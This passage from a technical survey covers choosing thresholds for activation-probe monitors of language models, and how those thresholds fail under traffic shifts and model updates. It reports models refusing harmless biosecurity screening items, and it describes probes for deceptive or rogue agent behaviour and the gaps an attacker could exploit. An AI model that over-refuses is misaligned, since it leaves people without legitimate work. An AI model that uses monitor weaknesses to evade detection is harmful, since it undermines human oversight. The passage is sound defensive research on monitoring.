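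Gao set a minimum of 40 such cases in advance and, because the study had fewer, labels the evidence insufficient. The study also has only one author and tests agents and models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. Of the 969 refusal test requests, 207 also appeared in the training data, but detection at the 5% limit was 70.7% without them, so the overlap explains little of the result. The study shows that a monitor can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

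### Choosing between probes

The same gap appears in a larger test of deceptive agents. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) replayed the transcripts of Gemini agents through the open model GLM-4.7-Flash and trained a probe on that model's activations to recognise false claims in the agents' reports to users. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but it detected only 7 of 37 deceptive runs at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%. These false-positive rates are per turn, so the share of honest runs with at least one false alert would be higher. Allowing a 2% rate instead of 1% triples the detections, so a small error in placing the threshold can greatly change how many deceptive runs the probe detects.

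An operator who picks the probe with the highest AUROC may therefore pick the wrong one. Narasimhan and Agarwal (2016), in *Support Vector Algorithms for Optimizing the Partial Area Under the ROC Curve*, give a small example with four positive and five negative units, here called harmful and harmless. Each probe ranks the nine units by score, with the highest in first place:

| | Places of harmful units | Places of harmless units |
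|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 1, 4, 5, 6 | 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 |
| Probe B | 1, 2, 7, 8 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 9 |

There are 20 ways to pair a harmful unit with a harmless one. Probe A ranks the harmful unit higher in 14 of them and probe B in 12, so their AUROCs are 0.70 and 0.60. But if the operator can accept no false alerts, A detects only its top-ranked harmful unit, while B detects its top two. A's higher AUROC comes from further down the ranking. It detects all four harmful units at a threshold that also flags two of the five harmless ones, but almost no operator could accept that rate of false alerts.

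Partial AUROC leaves out the part of the curve that the operator will never use. For false-positive rates from 0 to a limit β, it is

pAUROC = (1/β) × the area under the curve between 0 and β

The partial AUROC equals the average detection rate over that range. It is also the chance that a random harmful unit scores above a random harmless unit from the top-scoring share β. In the example, setting β to 20% leaves only the highest-scoring harmless unit for each probe, and the partial AUROC is 0.25 for A and 0.50 for B.

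The ordinary AUROC weights all false-positive rates equally, so rates below 1% get only a hundredth of the total weight. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) gives an example from network security, where only rates up to 0.01% are usable, so the other 99.99% of the range is irrelevant. The logarithmic version that Cunningham and colleagues used addresses this problem by giving low rates more weight.

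Monitors can also be trained to maximise partial AUROC. Gao retrained the refusal monitor this way for false-positive rates up to 10%. Ordinary AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false positives fell from 8.7% to 6.7%, so choosing by ordinary AUROC would have rejected the monitor that did better at that limit. However, Gao ran this experiment after seeing the test results. Training for rates up to 5% also lowered detection, from 71.9% to 57.4%. A narrow range leaves few harmless examples to learn from. With 1,000 harmless examples, only the ten with the highest scores fall within a 1% limit.

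Partial AUROC still averages over many thresholds, but the monitor will use only one. *Two-Way Partial AUC and Its Properties* (2015) shows that partial AUROC can favour the wrong classifier when the operator also requires a minimum detection rate, because it includes parts of the curve below that minimum. Once the operator has chosen a false-positive rate, it is more direct to compare classifiers by their detection rate at that rate. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) describes this measure as popular among antivirus companies. Partial AUROC is more useful when the false-positive rate is undecided, or when there are too few harmful examples to measure detection reliably at a single point.

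The operator should compare probes on data outside the calibration set. If they try twenty probes on the harmless calibration sessions and keep the one that looks best, its scores on those sessions will probably be lower than on new harmless ones. The threshold will then be too low, and the guarantee will no longer hold.

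## Weighing false alerts against missed cases

An operator who sets a false-positive limit of 1% or 5% implicitly decides how many harmless users to disturb to catch one more harmful case, even if nobody has calculated that number. The operator can also start by deciding how bad a false alert is compared with a missed case, and derive the threshold from that.

### The cost rule

Let C_F be the loss from a false alert and π the base rate. The loss from a miss, C_M, is the extra harm that results when the monitor does not raise an alert on a harmful unit, compared with when it does. C_M is smaller if the response to an alert often fails to prevent the harm.

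Suppose that a unit has score s and that, given this score, it is harmful with probability P. Raising an alert costs C_F × (1 − P) on average, because the alert is a mistake only if the unit is harmless. Staying silent costs C_M × P. The alert is therefore the cheaper choice when

P/(1 − P) > C_F/C_M

The left side is the odds that the unit is harmful. By Bayes' rule, these odds depend on the score and the base rate:

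P/(1 − P) = L(s) × π/(1 − π)

Here L(s) is the likelihood ratio, which is how common the score is among harmful units divided by how common it is among harmless ones. Combining the two lines gives the cost rule. The monitor should raise an alert when

L(s) > (C_F/C_M) × (1 − π)/π

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alert and 1 unit in 10,000 is harmful, the right side is 9,999/1,000, or about 10. The monitor should then flag any score that is at least ten times as common among harmful units as among harmless ones. When a score is exactly ten times as common, only about 1 in 1,000 units with that score is harmful, but missing that unit would be about as bad as falsely flagging the other 999.

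If L(s) rises with the score, as it should for a good probe, the rule amounts to a single threshold.

### A million conversations a day

Take an invented service with 1,000,000 conversations a day, of which 1 in 10,000, or 100, are harmful. Harmless scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0, harmful scores one with mean 3, and both have standard deviation 1. Dividing one normal curve by the other gives L(s) = e^(3s − 4.5). If k is the right side of the cost rule, the best threshold is

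t = 1.5 + (ln k)/3

When one miss is as bad as 1,000 false alerts, k is about 10 and t is 2.27. When it is as bad as 100, k is about 100 and t is 3.04. The table compares these thresholds with those for three round false-positive rates. Totals are in units of one false alert.

| Threshold | False-positive rate | False alerts | Harmful cases caught | Total cost if a miss costs 1,000 | Total cost if a miss costs 100 |
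|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.27 | 1.2% | 11,700 | 77 | 34,900 | 14,000 |
| 2.33 | 1% | 10,000 | 75 | 35,000 | 12,500 |
| 3.04 | 0.12% | 1,200 | 49 | 52,600 | 6,340 |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 46 | 54,600 | 6,360 |
| 3.72 | 0.01% | 100 | 24 | 76,500 | 7,740 |
| No monitor | 0% | 0 | 0 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

Small errors in the threshold hardly matter, but large ones matter a great deal. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alert, the 1% threshold does only slightly more harm overall than the best one. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the monitor with the 1% threshold is worse than no monitor, because its 10,000 false alerts do more harm than the 75 misses it prevents would have done.

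Each tenfold change in the cost ratio or the base rate moves the best threshold by 0.77. A weaker monitor has a larger shift. If the two means were only 2 apart, the shift would be 1.15.

The rule sets an unworkable threshold when a miss is catastrophic. If one miss counts as being as bad as 1,000,000 false alerts, the rule sets the threshold at −0.04, and the monitor flags 51% of harmless conversations. The calculation assumes that the ten-thousandth false alert of the day does no more harm than the first, which stops being true once reviewers can't keep up or users start to leave.

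### Fixing a false-positive budget instead

The alternative is to fix a limit on the false-positive rate. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, flagging the units with the highest likelihood ratios also catches as many harmful cases as possible within that limit. The two methods therefore rank units the same way and differ only in where they set the threshold.

Each budget implies that one miss is as bad as a certain number of false alerts, and we can find that number by solving the cost rule for it. In the example, a 1% budget is the best choice only if a miss is as bad as about 840 false alerts. The number is 85 for a 0.1% budget and 13 for a 0.01% budget. An operator who finds the number for their budget absurd has chosen the wrong budget.

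Setting a threshold from a false-alert budget requires only scores from harmless conversations. The cost rule also requires the base rate of harmful conversations, the distribution of their scores, and an estimate of how harmful a missed case is. The base rate is hard to measure when misuse is rare. If 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a random audit of 10,000 conversations has a 37% chance of finding none. Attackers can also change the base rate quickly.

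A budget is the better choice when there is a real limit, such as a fixed number of reviewers or a maximum refusal rate that customers will tolerate, or when the base rate is unknown. Its weakness is that it does not adjust for the amount of misuse, so in a month with little misuse, a 1% budget produces just as many false alerts but catches far fewer cases. The cost rule suits responses whose cost grows steadily with the number of alerts, such as running a second model, provided that the operator has at least a rough estimate of the base rate. A rough estimate may be enough, since an error by a factor of two moves the threshold in the example by only 0.23.

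The two methods also work well together, with the cost rule serving as a check on a budget. Alfano and colleagues set thresholds for their cyber misuse probe using budgets of 1% and 5% of harmless traces, which are complete records of agent sessions. On test data, the stricter threshold caught 80.2% of harmful traces and flagged 0.98% of harmless ones. The looser one caught 94.1% and flagged 5.44%. Moving to the looser threshold adds 13.9 percentage points of detection and 4.46 points of false positives, so it pays only if

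C_M/C_F > (4.46/13.9) × (1 − π)/π

About 45% of the test traces were harmful. At that rate, the looser threshold is the better choice as long as a miss is at least 0.4 times as bad as a false alert, which is an easy condition to meet. If 1 trace in 10,000 is harmful, a miss has to be at least 3,200 times as bad as a false alert.

The result also depends on which harmless traffic the operator counts. The harmless test traces were deliberately difficult. The same two thresholds flagged only 0.09% and 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions with real users. If detection rates stayed the same, the break-even point would fall from 3,200 to about 340.

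### The weights behind Gemini's probes

Google DeepMind has published the rule it used to choose thresholds in its research on probes for Gemini. Kramár and colleagues measure the error rate on several data sets and choose the threshold τ that minimises the weighted average

(w₁·error₁ + w₂·error₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

The researchers weighted false alerts on ordinary traffic at 50, missed attacks at 5 and false alerts on harmless questions about security at 2. They wanted the monitor almost never to flag ordinary prompts but considered an occasional false alert on a security question acceptable.

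These weights apply to error rates, so they are not the costs of single errors. The average cost per request is

C_F × (1 − π) × (false-positive rate) + C_M × π × (miss rate)

The data used to choose the threshold contained one set of ordinary traffic and one set of attacks, but no harmless security questions. The rule therefore minimised 50 times the first error rate plus 5 times the second. This is the same as minimising the average cost if

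50/5 = (C_F/C_M) × (1 − π)/π, or C_M/C_F = 0.1 × (1 − π)/π

If 1 request in 10,000 is an attack, the Gemini weights make one miss count as much as about 1,000 false alerts, even though they appear to make a false alert count ten times as much as a miss. The figure would be about 100 false alerts if 1 request in 1,000 were an attack, and 10,000 if 1 in 100,000 were. The same weights would give the threshold of 2.27 for the invented service.

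An earlier version gave misses a weight of 1, which at the same base rate treats one miss as being as bad as 200 false alerts. Kramár and colleagues abandoned it because the probes missed too many attacks. For the probe they selected, increasing the weight from 1 to 5 raised false alerts on short ordinary prompts from 0.21% to 0.7% and cut missed short attacks from 16.7% to 8.6%. On a million requests a day with 100 attacks, that would mean about 4,900 more false alerts and eight more attacks caught, or roughly 600 false alerts for each additional attack caught. That is worthwhile if a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alerts, as a weight of 5 implies, but not if it is only as bad as 200.

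The small weight for security questions doesn't necessarily mean that a false alert matters less to the people who ask them. If there were one harmless security question for every 25 ordinary requests, each false alert would count equally under weights of 2 and 50. If such questions were rarer, a false alert on one would count for more.

Because each data set has its own weight, the number of data sets also matters. Adding a second attack set with a weight of 5 would double the total weight on misses. The researchers also tried the budget method, which sets hard limits on the false-positive rate, but found the results confusing because the measure jumped whenever a probe crossed a limit. Early in the project, they had used an automated search for probe designs that minimised the largest weighted error rate instead of the average. The weights were 200 for ordinary traffic and 4 for misses,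 so a 0.5% false-positive rate counted as much as a 25% miss rate, and reducing any error except the largest did not improve the score.

### What a false alert costs

The harm from a false alert depends mostly on what happens next. If the system only logs the alert, the record takes up some storage and the user whose conversation is kept loses some privacy. An operator can tolerate many such alerts, though logged alerts achieve little until someone reads them.

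If a person takes five minutes to review each alert, the 10,000 false alerts at the 1% threshold in the example would take over 830 hours a day, the work of more than 100 full-time reviewers. The 100 false alerts at 0.01% would take about eight hours. Bista and colleagues describe a security team that receives 50,000 emails a day. At a 1% false-positive rate, its analysts receive about 500 legitimate emails daily, or 750 if the true rate is 1.5%. Once the team can't keep up with the queue, false alerts also delay the review of real ones.

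Reviewers waste less time when a larger share of alerts is correct. *StepShield* (2026) compares detectors of rogue behaviour by AI agents on a dataset where 8.1% of runs are rogue. A language model acting as judge caught 95.4% of the rogue runs with a 5.6% false-positive rate, so about 60% of its alerts were correct. A detector based on fixed patterns caught 86% but also flagged 78% of the harmless runs, so only 9% of its alerts were correct. If only 1 in 10,000 runs were rogue, a judge with the same error rates would be correct in only about one in 590 alerts.

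If an alert triggers a second model, a false alert causes one extra run of that model and a short delay. The extra run usually costs far less than a human review, and the user may not notice the delay.

When a false alert leads to a refusal, the user loses a legitimate answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that an earlier Anthropic system refused 0.38% of production traffic and added 23% to computation, which together limited its practical use. At a million conversations a day, a 0.38% refusal rate means 3,800 refusals daily.

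Much of the harm from false alerts falls on people doing legitimate work on dangerous subjects. In a biosecurity screening test described in *BioFirewall* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 37 of 100 harmless items, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. The two larger models also refused more than half of the items standing in for toxins, which left much of the screening undone. These refusals came from the models rather than a monitor, but a monitor that blocks a harmless request also leaves the user without an answer.

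Tests that measure only harm don't show how often a model refuses harmless requests. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) compared 44 models and found that the one with the least harmful output refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate.

Stopping a session is usually the most disruptive response, especially when an agent is halfway through a long task. The user can lose hours of work or be left with half-changed files. Alfano and colleagues give this as their reason for setting the false-positive budget per trace, since one false alert can interrupt a harmless session.

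They also show that some false alerts do more harm than others. At the 5% setting, their probe flagged 21% of the harmless passages in traces that contained misuse, but only 0.8% of the passages in entirely harmless traces. False alerts in traces with misuse mostly interrupt people who are misusing the model, and many of the flagged passages looked harmful on inspection. The overall false-alert rate, 10.8% of harmless passages, therefore exaggerates the burden on honest users.

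Since the harm from a false alert depends on the response it triggers, each response should have its own threshold. In the invented service, if one response's false alerts are ten times as harmful as another's and both responses prevent the same amount of harm, the first needs a threshold 0.77 higher. For email, Bista and colleagues propose that at most 10% of legitimate messages should go to an analyst or receive a stricter response, at most 1% should go to a specialist or be blocked, and at most 0.5% should be blocked automatically, in a way that staff can undo.

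### Cascades with two thresholds

A cascade starts with the monitor that uses less compute. In the version that Kramár and colleagues define, this monitor is a probe with two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. The system lets a request through if its score is at or below τ₁ and raises an alert if the score is at or above τ₂. It sends anything in between to a slower, more accurate model, which decides.

The lower threshold can be far below that of a probe working alone, because passing a harmless conversation to the second model is a much cheaper mistake than refusing it. Let c be the cost of one run of the second model. Suppose that this model wrongly flags a share β of the harmless conversations it receives and catches a share d of the harmful ones. Passing on a harmless conversation costs c + β·C_F on average, and passing on a harmful one saves d·C_M − c. The cost rule then says to pass a conversation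 on when

L(s) > (c + β·C_F)/(d·C_M − c) × (1 − π)/π

In this version of the invented service, an alert means a refusal. The loss is 1 for a wrong refusal, 100 for a miss and 0.01 for each run of the second model. The second model wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations and catches 90% of harmful ones, whatever score the probe gave them. The expected loss from a mistaken referral is then 0.02 instead of 1, and the best lower threshold is 1.77 instead of 3.04.

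The upper threshold depends on how often the second model misses harmful conversations. When a conversation is likely enough to be harmful, the 10% chance that the second model will miss it outweighs the risk of a wrong refusal. In the example, this happens once the probability of harm passes about 9%, at a score of 3.80.

| Design | Runs of the second model | Wrong refusals | Harmful cases caught | Total cost |
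|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone, threshold 3.04 | 0 | 1,200 | 49 | 6,340 |
| Second model alone | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 90 | 21,000 |
| Cascade, lower threshold 1.77 only | 38,800 | 390 | 80 | 2,750 |
| Cascade, thresholds 1.77 and 3.80 | 38,700 | 460 | 82 | 2,610 |

The cascade catches far more cases than the probe alone and refuses fewer than half as many harmless conversations. Most of the benefit comes from the lower threshold. The upper threshold catches about two more cases a day but also causes about 70 wrong refusals.

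The saving in computation is also large. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the cost of a cascade as

cost of stage 1 + f × cost of stage 2

where f is the share of harmless traffic that goes on to the second stage. At their illustrative costs of 0.1% of the main model's computation for a probe and 25% for a text classifier, sending on 3.9% of traffic costs about 1.1% instead of 25%.

These results depend on the two stages making different mistakes. The second model on its own would wrongly flag 10,000 harmless conversations a day. If its errors are unrelated to the probe's, the probe passes on only about 390 of those conversations. In the worst case, the same harmless features trigger both stages, so the probe passes on all 10,000 and the cascade costs more than the probe alone. The operator can measure this overlap by running the second model on harmless conversations that the probe has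 flagged. Cunningham and colleagues found that a cascade sometimes did slightly better than its stronger stage alone. They attribute this to uncorrelated errors, which meant that the weaker stage removed many more false positives than correct detections.

Kramár and colleagues choose the two thresholds by trying every pair on validation data. Placing them at equal distances from the best single threshold would be simpler, but they describe this as suboptimal. In the example, the best lower threshold is 1.27 below the best single threshold of 3.04, and the best upper one is 0.76 above it. The researchers also show that one fixed pair always achieves the lowest error, so random switching between policies is not needed to reach it. Randomising could help meet an exact computing budget, but it would let an attacker repeat a request until it got through.

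An operator can add further stages on the same principle. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for monitoring the company's internal traffic. Activation probes run first, followed by a model that reviews, an agent that investigates and a further automated investigation, before people respond. A false alert at each stage mainly wastes the resources used by the next stage, so the earliest thresholds can be the lowest.

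However, a cascade can't catch harmful conversations that its first stage doesn't flag. In the example, the probe flags only 89 of the 100 harmful conversations, so even a perfect second model would miss the other 11. Three stages that each catch 95% of the harmful cases they receive would together catch 86%. Operators can therefore set the first threshold by its detection rate instead of its false-positive rate. Anthropic did so for one of its cascades, choosing a level that flagged the vast majority of known attacks and sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. Even with a high detection rate on known attacks, the first stage can miss new ones. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, an attacker who can make the weak first model confidently classify a prompt as harmless can keep that prompt from reaching the stronger model.

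## Whether a threshold holds on new traffic

A threshold chosen from past scores limits future false alerts only if future harmless traffic resembles the calibration set. Both the 95% guarantee and the conformal guarantee assume this, and a larger calibration set does not help if the assumption is false.

A threshold can fail on new traffic even when the monitor scores every conversation as before, because the mix of users has changed. Suppose that security researchers account for 10% of harmless sessions and the monitor flags 5.5% of theirs, compared with 0.5% of everyone else's. The overall false-positive rate is 1%. If the researchers' share grows to 30%, the overall rate doubles to 2%.

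New traffic can also score differently from old traffic. Users may write in a language that the calibration set lacks. Longer conversations can raise false alerts, as they did for some of the Gemini probes. A new tool adds unfamiliar text, such as web pages or program output, to the model's context. In Gao's AgentDojo test, a monitor calibrated to a 10% limit flagged 18.7% of new harmless cases. A model update changes the activations even for the same text.

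More misuse does not by itself change the false-positive rate, which depends only on harmless units. But new kinds of misuse can change the detection rate without the operator noticing.

### How a threshold can fail while the ranking holds

In the earlier invented service, harmless scores average 0, harmful scores average 3, and a threshold of 2.33 gives a false-positive rate of 1%. The table shows what happens if the scores change but the threshold stays at 2.33.

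| Change in scores | AUROC | Harmless flagged | Harmful detected | Harmful detected after resetting the threshold to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.983 | 1% | 75% | 75% |
| All scores rise by 1 | 0.983 | 9.2% | 95% | 75% |
| All scores fall by 1 | 0.983 | 0.04% | 37% | 75% |
| Only harmless scores rise by 1 | 0.921 | 9.2% | 75% | 37% |

Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the AUROC, which depends on how often harmful units score above harmless ones. It can, however, multiply the false alerts or halve the detections, because an alert depends on whether a score exceeds a fixed threshold. Moving the threshold by the same amount restores exactly the original alerts.

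A linear probe produces exactly this kind of change if an update adds the same vector d to every activation. The new score is

w·(x + d) + b = s + w·d

so every score moves by w·d. If d is perpendicular to w, then w·d is zero and the scores do not move at all, however large d is.

In the last row of the table, harmless and harmful scores overlap more, so resetting the threshold restores the 1% rate but halves detection.

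### From curated prompts to real users

Public collections of harmless prompts are convenient for calibration, but real users write differently. In November 2026, Tehabsim and colleagues measured how much this matters for jailbreak detection. They tested five detectors on each of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, for a total of 20 combinations. Four of the detectors, including a linear probe, use the model's internal state, and the fifth measures only how unusual the text is. For each combination, they set a threshold at a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and then applied it to 500 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots.

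The false-positive rate exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations. It also did so in 19 of 20 on ToxicChat, another collection of real prompts. The linear probe gave these results:

| Model | WildChat prompts flagged, Dolly threshold | Attacks detected, Dolly threshold | Attacks detected, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 23.2% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 17.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
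| Mistral | 25.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 15.2% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

Chance explains little of this. The researchers calculated that with only 200 calibration prompts, the rate could reach about 9% by bad luck, and most combinations were above that. They also recalibrated one detector, MTK, on sets of ToxicChat prompts as small as the Dolly set. It then flagged fewer real users' prompts than it had with the Dolly threshold, so the source of the prompts mattered, not just their number. They did not repeat this check for the other detectors.

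The thresholds were too low because Dolly prompts score lower than real ones. For MTK and the linear probe, this may be partly because their harmless training examples included other Dolly prompts. An operator who calibrates on the same source as the training data may therefore set the threshold too low, even if no prompt appears in both sets. An automatic system assigned the harmless labels in WildChat, so some of the flagged prompts may have been real misuse. However, removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference.

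Calibrating on real prompts brought false positives close to 5% but lowered detection, as in the last row of the invented example. Detection also varied between types of attack. With MTK on Llama-2, harmful requests translated into Zulu had an AUROC of 0.90, but the detector caught only 3.4% of them. It caught 11.4% of a type of attack that adds an optimised string of text to the request. A slightly lower threshold would have caught all attacks of this second type, while raising the false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6%.

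### From one model version to the next

Companies regularly replace the models that their monitors read. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained linear probes on the older of two public versions of a model and set thresholds at a 1% false-positive rate. They then applied the probes and thresholds unchanged to the newer version. In ten of 18 such tests, the false-positive rate at least doubled, and in one it fell by more than half. The AUROC did not change by more than 0.006 in any test.

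The false-positive rate rose most from the base model Mistral-7B to its chat version, from 1.01% to 15.12%. Detection also rose, from 39.6% to 79.1%, because the threshold had in effect become much looser. The opposite happened between the first two versions of the chat model, where false positives almost disappeared and detection fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. This second failure is harder to notice because people don't report missing alerts.

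Most of these changes come from a shift in the harmless scores and a change in their spread. Shire and Kim rescaled the old harmless scores to the new mean and standard deviation and counted how many passed the threshold. In 57 of 63 tests, this predicted the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5. Adjusting only for the shift was as accurate in 46 tests. Real updates are therefore often close to the invented example, but they are not always a pure shift.

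Safety training seems to move the scores more than other fine-tuning does. When the researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on safety data, the error in the false-positive rate, measured on a logarithmic scale, was more than five times as large as after fine-tuning on general instructions. They suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side the probe treats as harmful, but this is an interpretation, and each comparison used a single training run.

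Model updates can also worsen the ranking. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested four kinds of probe on two models under twelve updates. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in at most 3% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. For probes that detect high-stakes requests, the median loss of AUROC was only 0.014, but detection at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 11.7 percentage points. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, report that ordinary probes on a small Qwen model lost about 8 to 10 points of AUROC after fine-tuning on refusals. Shire and Kim could not explain why their own probes were so much less affected, since the studies differ in models, data and training.

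Fine-tuning can also affect monitors built on sparse autoencoders. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues found in *Feature Drift* that a base model's features remain relevant in its chat version, but their values follow a different distribution. An operator can therefore keep a feature but should recheck its threshold.

#### From base models to their successors

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, October 2026) tested whether an auditor could reuse a probe when a company builds a new model on an old one. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models and applied them to two successors of each, the developer's chat version and a reasoning model trained on the outputs of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. The training prompts came from XSTest, where harmless prompts deliberately use alarming words, as in a question about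 how to kill a computer process.

The probe still ranked prompts about as well on XSTest. Its AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, even though the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°. Part of that rotation was probably perpendicular to the probe's weights and so could not affect the score.

Thresholds were much less reliable, and they failed most clearly across sets of prompts rather than across models. A threshold that caught 90% of unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, a different test. Tsatsos also tried the probes' default threshold, a score of zero. On the base models, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are not, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions. On the reasoning models, they flagged 38% to 68% of the same harmless OR-Bench prompts. This increase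 suggests that the threshold also drifted between models, but nobody had calibrated the default to a false-positive rate.

### Recalibrating the threshold

After a model update, the operator can run stored harmless prompts through the new model and reset the threshold from their scores, which requires no new labels. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 prompts in nine of their tests, and the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. Detection did not always return to its old level. For the Mistral chat model, it was 35.1%, compared with 39.6% before the update.

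The operator first needs to notice that the false-positive rate has changed, and the AUROC is nearly useless for that. Across 156 combinations of update and model layer, a check based on the AUROC detected only 2% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved. Counting how many stored harmless prompts now passed the threshold detected 94% of them and raised a false alarm in 11% of the other cases.

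Stored prompts don't help if the traffic has changed. Shire and Kim cite a concurrent study of the models OLMo-3 and Apertus, in which resetting the threshold restored the false-positive rate only when the harmless prompts came from the population for which the threshold was first set. The operator therefore needs recent traffic, which may include misuse. If 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, the misuse hardly affects the threshold, because it can make up at most a hundredth of the top 1% of scores. If 1 in 100 is harmful, the invented service would have a false-positive rate of about 0.4% instead of 1%, and detection would fall from 75% to 63%.

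#### Separate thresholds for groups

A separate threshold for each language, conversation length or tool protects the operator against changes in the mix of traffic. In the example with security researchers, setting each group's threshold to give a 1% rate would keep the overall rate at 1%, whatever each group's share of traffic.

Setting a separate threshold for each group requires more calibration data. Limiting a group's false-positive rate to 1% with 95% confidence takes at least 299 independent harmless units from that group. With ten groups, the chance that at least one exceeds its limit could still be as high as 50%. Reducing that to 5% takes 528 units per group, or 5,280 in all. Groups with equal false-positive rates can also differ in how well attacks are detected, and an attacker who can choose a group will choose the one with the lowest detection rate. Attackers can easily join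 a group based on what users say about themselves, such as "security researcher".

Some groups will have too little data to set a threshold. For these groups, the monitor should abstain, passing each case to a text monitor or a person instead of deciding automatically. A threshold borrowed from another group would still produce alerts, but their error rate would be unknown. Abstaining is safe only if the operator counts those cases as unmonitored, because the lack of alerts would otherwise suggest that the group has no misuse.

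#### When the scores no longer rank correctly

If a probe ranks new cases badly, changing the threshold won't fix it. *Cross Dataset Transfer Evaluation of Deception Probes*, a forum post, reports an average AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91 for probes tested on new examples from the data set they were trained on. Across 30 tests on other data sets, the average was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing. The models were small, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, studied scores for detecting harmful prompts. When prompts were changed without altering their meaning, performance at the old threshold declined more than the ranking did. When both harmful and harmless prompts were encoded in Base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits, the scores no longer separated them.

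The usual remedy is to retrain the probe. In Duan's tests, retraining after an update recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also tried a repair without labels, which runs the same prompts through the old and updated models and fits a map from the new activations to the old ones. Judged by AUROC, it repaired all 111 probes that needed it. But a probe repaired this way still needs a new threshold. When Shire and Kim kept the old one, the false-positive rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests with one type of map and in 13 of 27 with another.

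Retraining can also improve detection of one attack while worsening detection of others. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced some of MTK's harmful reference examples with ones resembling the optimised-string attack. Detection of that attack rose from almost nothing to 100% on Llama-3 and Vicuna. On Mistral it fell, and average detection of the other eleven attack types dropped from 47% to about 10%.

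### What the alert rate can reveal

The alert rate, the share of all units that the monitor flags, is easy to track because it needs no labels. With F for the false-positive rate, D for the detection rate and π for the base rate, it is

alert rate = (1 − π) × F + π × D

When misuse is rare, almost all alerts are false. In the invented service, a 1% threshold produces about 10,000 false alerts a day and 75 correct ones. If the monitor stopped detecting misuse entirely, the total would fall by 75. The daily number of false alerts varies randomly by about 100, so the operator probably wouldn't notice the drop. A steady alert rate is therefore some evidence that the false-positive rate is steady, but almost no evidence that the detection rate is.

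Adjusting the threshold to keep the alert rate steady can reduce detection. If 5% of traffic becomes harmful and the monitor is limited to flagging 1%, it can detect at most a fifth of the misuse. Shire and Kim measured this effect by keeping the threshold at the same rank among unlabelled prompts after an update. When the harmful share rose from 1% to 5% at the same time, detection fell to between 21% and 23% in seven of their tests. Resetting the threshold on harmless prompts had given at least 35%. When the harmful share was 25%, the same-rank threshold detected 5% or less of the harmful prompts.

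A sudden change in the alert rate is still worth investigating, but someone has to read a sample of the alerts to tell whether scores on harmless traffic have drifted or an attack has begun. After a model update, the operator can also rescore a stored set of harmful prompts to check whether the monitor still detects them. This will reveal a failure like the one between the two Mistral chat models, but not a failure to detect new kinds of attack.

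### Whether causal features should hold up better

A probe can fail on new data because it learned a cue that happened to accompany harm in its training data. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, studied models that read both images and text. A question about how to serve a dish, for example, may be harmless with a photograph of fresh food and harmful with one of spoiled food. On two public tests of such cases, probes that could not read the question reached AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.90 on new images. Probes trained on one test and applied to another scored between 0.48 and 0.67. The researchers did not test whether a feature that causes the model's behaviour would have done better.

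There is a plausible argument that a threshold would hold on new traffic if the feature it monitors causes harmful answers. If alarming words raise feature A, and such words usually come before a harmful answer in the calibration data, then A predicts harmful answers in that data. It would predict them less well if crime novelists started using the service, because they use alarming words for harmless purposes. Now suppose that a high value of feature B makes the model write harmful answers. New users send different prompts, but the model's weights stay the same, so B's effect on the answer should stay the same too.

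This argument is weaker for model updates, which change the weights and may also change what B does. It also does not apply directly to monitors for harmful requests, because a user's intention exists before the model computes any activation. The activation may result from that intention but cannot cause it.

The false-positive rate can change even when the causal effect of B is stable, because the rate depends on how often harmless conversations have high values of B. Suppose B produces a harmful answer only when the model also fails to refuse. New users could then raise B often without receiving any harmful answers, and the old threshold would produce more false alerts even though the effect of B was unchanged.

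## How deployed probe monitors set their thresholds

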